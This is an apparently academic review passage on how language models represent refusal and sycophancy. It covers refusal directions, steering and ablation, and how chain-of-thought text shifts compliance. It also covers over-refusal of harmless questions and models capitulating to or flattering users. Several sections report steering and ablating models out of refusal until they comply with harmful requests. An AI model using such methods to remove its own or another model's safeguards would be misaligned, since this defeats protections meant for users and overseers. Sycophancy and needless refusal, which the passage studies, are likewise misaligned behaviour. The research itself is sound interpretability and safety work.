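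Llama's general abilities collapsed before steering had any useful effect. At a steering strength of 10, MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to 0% after plain training and from 31.5% to 4.0% after reasoning-augmented training. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama's representations of safety and general knowledge overlap. Alternatively, the same strength may be a much larger relative change in Llama, because activations differ in length between models and the added vector was not scaled to match.

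From these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose a three-way trade-off between spreading refusal over many components, steering toward safety without harming other abilities, and correcting safety behavior with small local edits. None of their methods achieved all three. Reasoning-augmented training made Gemma correctable, but its refusals depended on a few MLP blocks. ORPO spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, but the model refused 31.6% of harmless questions, and steering away from refusal only reduced this to 20.4%.

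This was observed in nine fine-tuned models, and the study does not show that the three goals must conflict. Some of the supporting evidence concerns other properties. For example, the researchers count the extra text a model must generate as a drawback of reasoning-augmented training, though output length is not one of their three goals. The steering results come from single runs, and the researchers did not steer the layer 31 block that mattered most in Llama.

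### Was it the reasoning?

Reasoning-augmented responses are longer than plain ones, share an opening marker and imitate the style of GPT-4o, which wrote all the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the length or style of the reasoning. Training a version of the model on equally long but irrelevant text between the same markers would have shown whether the content of the reasoning mattered.

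An experiment on a different task suggests that this control is important. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations on a five-point scale, with or without a written explanation of each rating. Explanations improved the predicted ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality tested. They also raised entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in the middle layers and lowered it at the output, so the model seemed to settle on a rating later in the network. This resembles the gradual build-up in Llama and Qwen. But some kinds of random word sequences also improved the ratings, provided they shared vocabulary with the real explanations, so extra text can help even when it contains no reasoning.

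An older study points the other way. In 2024, before researchers had compared refusal directions across training formats, Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, examined the gradients that responses with and without reasoning produce in each layer. They did not fine-tune anything. For 500 examples per task, they computed the gradient of the loss for the attention weights in every layer and summarized each gradient matrix by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. If $s_i$ is this norm in layer $i$ of $N$, their measure of unevenness is the average jump between neighboring layers:

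$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |s_{i+1} - s_i|$$

The researchers compared three kinds of response for Qwen2-1.5B on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems: the bare answer, a short solution and a detailed solution by GPT-4o. For the value projection, which determines what information an attention head passes on, the unevenness of the gradients was 17.32 with the bare answer, 2.36 with the short solution and 0.64 with the detailed one. On a set of commonsense questions, the corresponding figures were 27.40, 4.01 and 0.82. The gradients hardly changed when the researchers instead used encyclopedia passages of increasing length, so they concluded that detailed reasoning, not length, had evened them out.

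Much of the fall may reflect smaller gradients. The measure uses absolute differences, so norms of 100, 60 and 20 in three layers give an unevenness of 40, while norms of 10, 6 and 2 give 4, even though the proportions are the same. The researchers also averaged the loss over the tokens of each response. A bare answer has only a few tokens, which are hard to predict without intermediate steps, so its average loss is high. A detailed solution adds hundreds of tokens that are easy to predict from the ones before, which lowers the average. The encyclopedia test does not rule this out, because even its shortest passages were far longer than a bare answer, and their later tokens may be about as hard to predict as their earlier ones.

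Even a reliable measure of gradient size would not show where a model represents a behavior. A gradient describes how the weights in a layer would have to change to lower the loss on an example. A layer whose weights already work well for the behavior has a small gradient, even if the behavior depends heavily on that layer. A layer with a large gradient may change in ways that affect only the wording. Li and colleagues also measured only attention weights, but MLP blocks were the components that stood out in the reasoning-trained models.

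### The written reasoning as part of the mechanism

All of these measurements look for refusal in weights and activations. When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning it has written could also hold part of the decision. Let $c$ be the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes for a prompt $x$. The probability that it complies is

$$P(\text{comply} \mid x) = \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid x)\, P(\text{comply} \mid x, c)$$

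An intervention can change which reasoning the model writes, how it responds to that reasoning, or both. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason by training on the outputs of a much larger model.

They computed a difference-in-means direction at the end of the prompt from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. Then they steered the model away from refusal on 100 other harmful instructions, all of which it normally refused. In one condition, they kept the reasoning from the unsteered run and let the model rewrite only its final answer. In another, they let it write new reasoning under steering. They also gave that new reasoning back to the model as if it were its own, with the steering turned off. The table shows how often the model complied.

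| Reasoning before the answer | Answer without steering (%) | Answer with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 39 |
| Written under steering | 48 | 94 |
| None | not reported | 70 |

The 48% result is the best evidence that part of the decision depends on the text. In that condition, the model computed every activation from the prompt and the reasoning, with no steering vector. Only the text differed from the 0% condition, so the text must have led the model to comply. When the original reasoning was kept, steering could change only how the model responded to that text, and more than half the refusals remained.

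The two effects are nearly additive, since 39 and 48 sum to 87, close to the 94% for both together. Steering the activations and replacing the text may therefore work largely on different prompts, or each may supply part of what the model needs to comply. We can't tell which from the rates alone. Steering with a direction taken from the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the prompt gave a similar 43% with the original text, so the choice of position does not explain why steering was weak.

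Yang and colleagues also conclude that the original reasoning counteracts steering, because compliance rose from 39% to 70% when they removed it. This conclusion is less certain, since they do not report how often the model complied with no reasoning and no steering. Removing the reasoning puts a reasoning model in an unfamiliar situation, which could weaken refusal by itself.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. The model interrupted at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it reasoned first, and at 99% if it didn't. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The paper therefore used the filler condition as its baseline and found that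 the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect. A filler condition would be just as useful in studies of refusal.

The 48% might also reflect copying, because a steered chain of thought may contain a plan for the harmful answer, or most of the answer itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar effect in arithmetic. When Qwen2.5 models solved problems themselves, the answer emerged step by step and was almost never available early. But when they received a finished solution, they mostly read off the stated answer instead of following the steps. The reasoning from the steered run was also a finished text when the model received it. A researcher could test whether a judgment about the request matters more than harmful detail by deleting one or the other from the text and repeating the experiment.

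The study is also limited to one model and 100 instructions. Its results varied with the layer steered, so the reported rates describe steering at favorable layers. The classifier that sorted answers into refusals and compliance agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses. That is accurate enough to detect a gap between 0% and 48%, but differences of a few points mean little. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether particular reasoning steps caused the final decision.

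### How much depends on the first sentence

Other reasoning models also refuse or comply depending on what they happen to write in their chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four of these models without steering. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the chain affects the outcome, answers that share a chain should vary less than answers to the same prompt from different chains.

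| Model | Average spread, all answers to a prompt | Average spread, answers sharing a chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and some of the fall would occur by chance. Suppose the chain has no influence and just one of 25 answers complies. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20. It is 0.40 within the chain that contains the compliant answer and 0 within each of the other four, so the average within a chain is 0.08. When an outcome is rare, the spread can therefore fall by more than half even if the chain has no effect.

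Individual prompts give clearer evidence. When asked to teach identity theft, the distilled Llama wrote five reasoning chains and gave ten answers after each. All ten answers complied fully after two of the chains, and all ten refused after each of the other three. Chance could hardly produce such a clean split, so the outcome depended on the reasoning and was not fixed by the prompt.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point where this happened. They selected 32 such prompts for each of two models, cut the chains off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times. In the distilled Llama, the first sentence often fixed the outcome. Chains that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to compliance, with an average score of 0.98, while those that began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led to refusal, with a score of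 0.00. The same openings had similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher.

A model that reasons first may still make its decision at only a few token positions. The distilled Llama had hundreds of tokens to reason about the request, but on these prompts its answer depended on an opening phrase. Qi and colleagues found much the same in chat models without reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually over the chain of reasoning. OpenAI trained that model with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies, while the distilled models learned by imitating finished chains. This difference in training could explain the contrast, but so could the models' differences in size and architecture.

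### Decisions that come before the reasoning

A chain of thought can influence the answer even if the model was already leaning one way before it began to write. Probes at the end of the prompt test for such a leaning. Mendi and Bent compared Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with a version they fine-tuned to output its decision immediately. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "speak" case above a randomly chosen "stay silent" case. Guessing scores 0.5.

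In the version trained to decide directly, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997. In the reasoning version, a probe at the same position scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, the score rose to 0.976. The format appears to determine the token at which a probe can predict the decision. This is close to the comparison that refusal research lacks, although the reasoning version had not been trained on the task. The high score after the reasoning is also less informative than it looks, because the residual stream by then contains the reasoning and the probe may only be detecting a conclusion the model has already written.

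Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the opposite pattern in reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the choice before the model gave its answer, and in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Steering along the corresponding direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. When steering reversed a decision, the reasoning often justified the new one.

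The tasks may explain the difference. It is often obvious from a question whether it calls for a tool, but harder to judge when to interrupt a conversation. Harmful requests probably include both easy and hard cases. The model may decide at once on a request for a bomb recipe, while its decision on a borderline request may depend on how it first describes the request. This would fit the results for GPT-OSS-20B, which gave the same verdict on most prompts whatever it wrote.

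The results of Yang and colleagues are also compatible with early decisions. They took their steering vector from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and it was most effective when the model could write new reasoning while being steered. An early leaning can thus shape the reasoning, which can then strengthen the leaning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe that could measure such an early leaning for refusal. It tests how well a difference-in-means direction between "yes" and "no" answers predicts the answer from the last token before the reasoning starts.

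The outcome can also change at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a sudden drop in a probe's refusal score at the last tokens of the reasoning and traces it to individual attention heads, some of which push toward refusal and others against it. Even a clear written verdict does not fully determine the answer. In about 15% of their model's failures, Hu and colleagues found sound reasoning followed by a harmful answer or faulty reasoning followed by a safe one.

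If part of a refusal is in the text, removing a direction from the activations should be less effective. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on their four models by ablating directions taken from the end of the prompt and from the reasoning. Ablation increased compliance in all four, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Arditi and colleagues had seen almost no such damage. But the two studies used different models, and long chains of thought give small disturbances more chance to accumulate, so the damage alone does not show that refusal and reasoning share directions.

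## Separating a decision from the way it is worded

Most measurements of refusal so far come from the end of the prompt. At that point, a model that is about to refuse has to represent both that it will refuse and how the refusal will begin. A new output format changes the words but may not change where the model represents the decision. If so, the different directions, stable ranks and components that researchers have found in different formats might reflect only the preparation of different words.

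### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a harmful prompt shifts the activation by $d + w$, where $d$ carries the decision to refuse and $w$ prepares the words. Two formats share $d$ but have different wording vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and all three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A researcher who computes a difference-in-means direction in each format gets $d + w_1$ and $d + w_2$, and their cosine similarity is

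$$\frac{(d+w_1)\cdot(d+w_2)}{\lVert d+w_1\rVert\,\lVert d+w_2\rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The two directions look quite different, although the decision is identical. Steering along either one adds the same $d$, so both cause refusals, but the refusals are worded differently.

Ablation gives a messier result. Removing the first format's direction from a prompt in the second format leaves

$$(d + w_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(d + w_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}d + w_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}w_1$$

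Half of the decision signal remains, which may be enough to cause a refusal. A direction found in one format can therefore fail to stop refusals in another, even if both formats use the same decision.

| Measurement | If only the wording changes | If the decision moves |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with another format's direction | Causes refusals, perhaps in different words | Has little effect |
| Removing what the directions share | Stops refusal in both formats | Leaves refusal in at least one |
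| Layers where the formats diverge | Mostly late ones | Early or middle ones too |

Both explanations could be partly right. A format could also change which requests a model refuses without moving the decision anywhere.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for several reasons, and each reason has its own usual wording. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of requests that models decline in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

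In Gemma, directions from different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Similarity was highest between hate speech and crime (0.92) and lowest between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous (−0.06). Directions from fresh samples of the same category almost always had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

Yet the directions had much the same effect. At the highest steering strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful test prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had less effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

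Part of this agreement is a ceiling effect, because differences between directions can't be seen when the model refuses everything. At a strength of 60 instead of 100, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while the direction for crime made it refuse all of them. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' effects differ at moderate strength and converge at high strength.

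The reason the model gave did vary at full strength. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma always cited its own limits. When asked about stealing from an old lady, a model steered this way replied that it was an AI and not capable of theft. With a direction for inappropriate topics, the reply condemned the theft as immoral and illegal. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the first direction still produced more appeals to safety than to the model's limits.

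The categories also differ in subject matter, so Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts used to derive some directions, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals each added only 4 to 7 of them, and two other rewrites had no effect. The stated reason for a refusal can therefore be at least partly separated from the topic.

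The ablation results are harder to interpret. Removing a safety direction from Gemma left at most 15% of the refusals in each safety-related category, but 34% to 45% in the four categories unrelated to safety. The non-safety refusals may depend on an additional mechanism, or part of a shared signal may have survived because their wording is different, as in the calculation above.

Joad and colleagues also report that a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1% of Gemma's refusals, while no single category's direction stopped more than 14.1%. They see this as a sign of a shared core, but in their detailed results, 81.1% is the best of five runs that used only short questions with clear-cut refusals. An unfiltered mixture averaged 45.8%, and 32 prompts from one safety dataset reached 75.8%. Using clear examples of refusal may therefore matter more here than mixing categories.

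### Breaking a direction into features

To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$z = \phi(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, and the function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of $W_d$. If only latents 5 and 90 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction $\hat h$ is twice the direction of latent 5 plus half the direction of latent 90, plus the constant $b_d$. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the number of active latents. Researchers hope that each latent then responds to something a person can recognize, such as requests for legal advice.

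The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 latents per layer. Joad and colleagues scored each latent by how often it was active on harmful prompts that the model refused, minus how often it was active on harmless prompts that it answered. A latent active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.7. Steering Gemma along the average direction of the ten highest-scoring latents made it refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Random latents had a much weaker effect.

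The researchers then listed the top 1,000 latents for each category. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 latents were on all 11 lists. The rest were on only some lists, and some of them matched particular domains or styles, such as requests to transcribe audio or short replies like "I don't understand". On this account, a shared core controls whether the model refuses, and more specialized latents shape how it refuses.

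The size of the core is uncertain. A sparse autoencoder leaves most latents at zero at any one token position, so a list of 1,000 may include many whose scores are close to zero. These latents could appear on all 11 lists even if they are unrelated to refusal. The labels are also ambiguous. GPT-4 labeled one shared latent "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. Both labels describe what the user asked for, so the latent may detect a kind of request rather than represent a decision.

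### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the prompts more tightly by writing them in sets of four with the same topic and similar phrasing. In one prompt, the model lacks the knowledge to answer, for example because the request is for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. In another, it should decline on safety or privacy grounds, for example because the person is real. The other two prompts are nearly identical to these, but the model can answer them. The researchers kept 213 sets on which six models all refused and answered as intended.

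Subtracting the activations for the answerable counterparts gave one direction for ignorance and one for safety. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and a half of the way through the network. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between them. This adds no evidence, because the projection is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ for two directions with cosine similarity $c$, which gives 0.71 even when they are perpendicular.

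The overlap was also asymmetric. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals was about 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but a probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. A single decision worded in two ways would not obviously produce this asymmetry. The second probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would not help it recognize a dangerous request.

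In the last layers, the directions for the two kinds of refusal diverged. Son and colleagues passed the final-layer directions through the unembedding to see how they changed token scores. The shared part raised the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model commits to refusing and later settles on the reason.

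The steering results fit this description. Adding either direction generally raised refusals of answerable prompts, strongly in Llama and less so in Gemma. On one matched pair of prompts, adding only the part specific to ignorance produced a reply focused on missing information, while adding only the part specific to safety produced one focused on harm. The researchers did not count how often this happens.

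The word "sorry" is a weak point in this account, because the shared part of the final-layer directions may mainly produce a common opening. In that case, the commitment would itself be a matter of wording. The similarity in earlier layers is better evidence for a shared decision, but the researchers did not decode those layers into words.

### One judgment under different instructions

Changing the reason for a refusal changes more than its wording. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held the judgment fixed and changed only how the model had to express it. They asked models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct. In some versions "Yes" meant correct, in others "No" did, and in others the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

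They measured performance by AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means incorrect answers usually score higher than correct ones. AUROC needs no cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect", so a bias toward "Yes" does not by itself lower it.

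Jang and colleagues computed a direction $w$ that separates correct from incorrect answers in the final layer under the ordinary Yes/No question. To find the part that concerns expression, they ran the same input under two instructions and subtracted the activations:

$$h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)}$$

If the model judges the input the same way both times, the judgment largely cancels and the effect of the instruction remains. Over many inputs these differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $E$, the isolated judgment is the readout along

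$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

The researchers then tested instructions they had not used to estimate $E$. The table gives AUROC, and the last row is for a new readout fitted to each instruction.

| Source of the score | Negated question | "No" means correct | "False" means correct | "0" means correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.769 |
| Original readout | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
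| Isolated judgment | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| New readout | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.810 |

On average, the changed instructions lowered AUROC by 0.127 for the verdict, 0.129 for the original readout and 0.024 for the isolated judgment. The contrast was sharper for safety judgments, where the original readout scored 0.480, no better than chance, when the question asked the reverse, and the isolated judgment scored 0.891. Removing random directions, or the directions along which activations vary most, did not have this effect.

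A researcher with only the original readout could easily have concluded that the new instruction moved or destroyed the judgment. The same mistake is possible in refusal research, where a direction found in one format may fail in another because part of it concerns wording.

The disruption appears late in the network, which also fits the wording explanation. Halfway through, the original readout scored about 0.78 on the ordinary question, the negated question and the question where "No" meant correct. Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 on the ordinary question and about 0.64 on the other two. Replacing Yes/No with letters or full sentences had little effect. The drop came from reversing what an answer means, which is a larger change than a new opening phrase.

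All of this concerns a single set of weights given different prompts. Fine-tuning on a new format changes the weights, which can affect earlier layers. Jang and colleagues also removed the directions only from their readout, not from the running model, so they did not test whether the model uses the isolated judgment.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied models that choose the better of two answers. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 models agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while a probe on the models' activations agreed 84.6%. Removing the influence of length, position and other surface features lowered the probe's agreement to 68.6%. The researchers show that the preference can be decoded and, separately, that editing activations changes verdicts, but they do not claim that the models used the decodable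 preference.

Their interventions also complicate any argument based on depth, because a signal that becomes readable late in the network may reflect a decision the model made much earlier. Copied activations began to change the verdict a median of 58% of the way through the network, but translating activations directly into output tokens did not reveal the final verdict until 91%.

### When the test fixes the wording

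A multiple-choice test reduces the wording of an answer to one letter, and a steering vector may only push toward that letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked this with social situations labeled taboo, normal or expected. They computed steering vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that encodes "expected" should favor the letter that now stands for "expected".

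After the answer letters were reassigned, steering with the vectors still mostly shifted answers toward the old letters. Across five reassignments in four models, it moved the score toward the original letter by 3.00 to 4.13, and toward the intended meaning by −0.97 to 2.18. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Taking the vector from the end of the description, before the answer options appeared, reduced the effect by 98%. On another set of moral judgments, however, steering followed the meaning more than the letter.

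They also tested published steering vectors for three behaviors in Llama-2-7B and 13B, using the original A/B questions and open questions whose answers three language models scored. The hallucination vector worked in both tests. The refusal vector produced a large gain on A/B questions but had no measurable effect on open answers, where the change was −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, lowered the A/B score by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in open answers by 1.11. The two tests use different scales and steering strengths, so only the signs are comparable.

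This weakens conclusions about open-ended behavior from steering studies that rely on multiple-choice questions, including those of Tan, Braun and their colleagues. It doesn't weaken the evidence for the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which was derived from ordinary requests and caused refusals in open replies. The answer format can also interfere with the behavior that a test is meant to measure. Epifantsev and colleagues found that requiring a letter answer changes both refusal and its internal signal, clearly in Llama-3.1-8B but only weakly in Qwen3-8B.

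### Which refusal results hold up

Kim and Kim's behavioral results are the hardest to explain by wording, because their models differed in which requests they answered. The gap also persisted with more training data. The table shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Safety responses | 256 examples | 512 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
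| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 37% | 36% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 32% | 24% |

When the safety data contained only stock refusals, adding more of it made the model reject more and more harmless questions, but this did not happen when the data contained only reasons. So the format of the responses changed the decisions themselves. These figures don't show whether it also moved the decisions to other directions or layers.

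Yang and colleagues' experiment also holds up, because replacing the model's reasoning text was enough to make it comply more often. In a reasoning model, the decision and its wording are not clearly separate, because the wording feeds back into the decision.

Nguyen and colleagues found a distinct refusal direction after reasoning-augmented training, but its distinctness is only partly supported, because the shared opening marker could account for much of it. Comparing layers helps a little to test this explanation. In Gemma, the directions from all three training methods became more alike in layers 13 to 21 and diverged again later, as the wording explanation predicts. In Qwen, only the directions from plain training and ORPO converged in the middle layers. The one from reasoning-augmented training stayed apart throughout, which is harder to attribute to the next word. The causal components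 the researchers identified are all in late layers, where decision and wording are hardest to tell apart.

Varied openings fare worst. Labunets measured activations just before the first word of the reply, and different first words would raise stable rank there whatever happened to the decision. The weaker effect of ablation seems like stronger evidence, but the wording explanation predicts it too. Suppose that refusals use $n$ equally common openings, so that the activations are $d + w_i$ and their average is $r = d + \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j$. Ablating $r$ then leaves

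$$(d + w_i) - r = w_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w_j$$

Ablation removes the decision signal $d$ completely. With one opening, it also removes the entire wording signal, but with 16, the wording signal keeps 15/16 of its squared length. The model may therefore still write its usual opening, and the rest of the refusal tends to follow. Ablation would then fail to prevent the refusal even though the decision was still represented in the same place.

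The extended refusals of Abu Shairah and colleagues resist ablation, but this doesn't show that the decision to refuse moved, because the researchers estimated the ablated direction just before a neutral overview.

The method of Jang and colleagues suggests a way to test whether training format affects the decision to refuse or only its wording. A researcher could instruct each fine-tuned model to decline the same requests both briefly and at length, estimate the directions that change with the instruction, remove them from the refusal direction, and ablate what is left. If that stopped refusals equally well in models trained on short and extended formats, the training format would have changed the wording but not where the decision is represented.

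## Sycophancy and the format of agreement

A sycophantic model can please a user by changing its answer from B to C, or by writing "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and then defending C at length. Researchers have used both formats to look for sycophancy inside models, so they also have to separate the decision to agree from the words that express it.

### Forms of sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. A model can give up a correct answer because the user objects to it, which is called capitulation. It can also agree with an opinion the user has stated, or praise and reassure the user without adopting any of their claims.

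In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. To test capitulation, they had the models answer mathematical and medical questions in their own words, then gave increasingly forceful rebuttals. To test agreement with opinions, they described a user's background and beliefs and asked the model to choose between two positions. For social sycophancy, which includes reassurance, they asked mostly for open-ended advice. Another model judged whether the replies validated the user emotionally, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's premise. The table gives the scores before and after supervised fine-tuning.

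| Form of sycophancy (%) | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | 65.9 → 53.4 | 78.4 → 60.5 | 59.0 → 50.9 |
| Agreement with opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 84.8 |
| Social sycophancy | 41.2 → 76.6 | 52.9 → 83.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered capitulation in all three models and raised the other two scores. The scores before fine-tuning are less reliable because base models often write incoherent replies, and the researchers excluded those replies. Still, a single tendency to please would not easily produce changes in opposite directions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) also cites work by Vennemeyer and colleagues that used difference-in-means directions to separate sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement.

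Reply formats vary too, and studies of opinions often compare only the probabilities of two answer letters, which can miss a change in what the model would write. In an example from *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 2 27B at first sided with a user posing as John Locke. Steering it with a vector for a skeptical character made it write "I must respectfully disagree" but did not change its A/B answer. This is only one example, but Gao and colleagues had also found a sycophancy vector that moved A/B answers and open answers in opposite directions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues derived a sycophancy direction from pairs of answers that differed only in the final letter, then used it to score whole training datasets. That direction may not measure agreement in ordinary prose as well as it does in letter answers.

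### Attention heads, or no usable direction

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (January 2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues reported that a small set of middle-layer attention heads gives the best control over whether a model gives in when challenged. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA and let the models answer in their own words. Then they objected, for example with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and let the models answer again.

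The researchers trained probes to distinguish capitulation from holding firm. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and probes on the MLP blocks reached 97.3%. Only a few of the probes on individual attention heads were highly accurate. The researchers then used the probes' weight vectors as directions to steer the models away from capitulation. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

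| What the researchers steered | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| MLP blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Steering the heads gave the best control in both models, although steering along a random direction produced about a third of the reduction in Llama. The effect was smaller on other questions. In Gemma, steering the heads lowered capitulation from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU and from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions.

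In September 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for capitulation in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions, again in their own words, and then faced an objection in one of four styles, such as simple doubt or an appeal to expertise. For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, the researchers subtracted the average activation for holding firm from the average for giving in. They averaged these differences and tested the resulting direction on held-out questions.

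The direction reached an AUROC of 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, well below the 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same procedure perfectly distinguished prompts that contained an objection from those that did not, so it could find a direction that existed. Such a search can easily mislead. In an early pilot with 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it but only 0.53 on new questions.

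Both studies used free-form answers, so the difference between letters and prose can't explain their results. But Aamir and Bin Adil read activations at the last token before the second reply, while Genadi and colleagues read them at a different position. Genadi and colleagues' analysis of what the heads attend to covers the tokens in which the model apologizes and gives its new answer. If the apology also affected the activations their probes read, an accuracy of 99.6% would be unsurprising, since "My apologies" is easy to tell apart from "I understand your doubt, but".

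Even so, steering the heads did more than suppress apologies. Without steering, Gemma correctly answered that the T. rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus, but changed its answer when challenged. With steering, it still wrote "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", but then repeated the correct answer, so the model can apologize without changing its answer.

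A follow-up study, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), allows a more direct comparison because it includes Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models from January. The researchers again read activations just before the reply, but also examined every attention head. The best of the 672 heads had an AUROC of 0.650. When they shuffled the labels, the best head exceeded 0.655 in 5% of cases, so 0.650 could be chance. Neither model size nor the choice of heads over the residual stream can therefore explain why the two groups disagree about this model. The remaining differences include the questions, the examples each group contrasted and the position at which each read the activations.

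### Giving in while writing the reply

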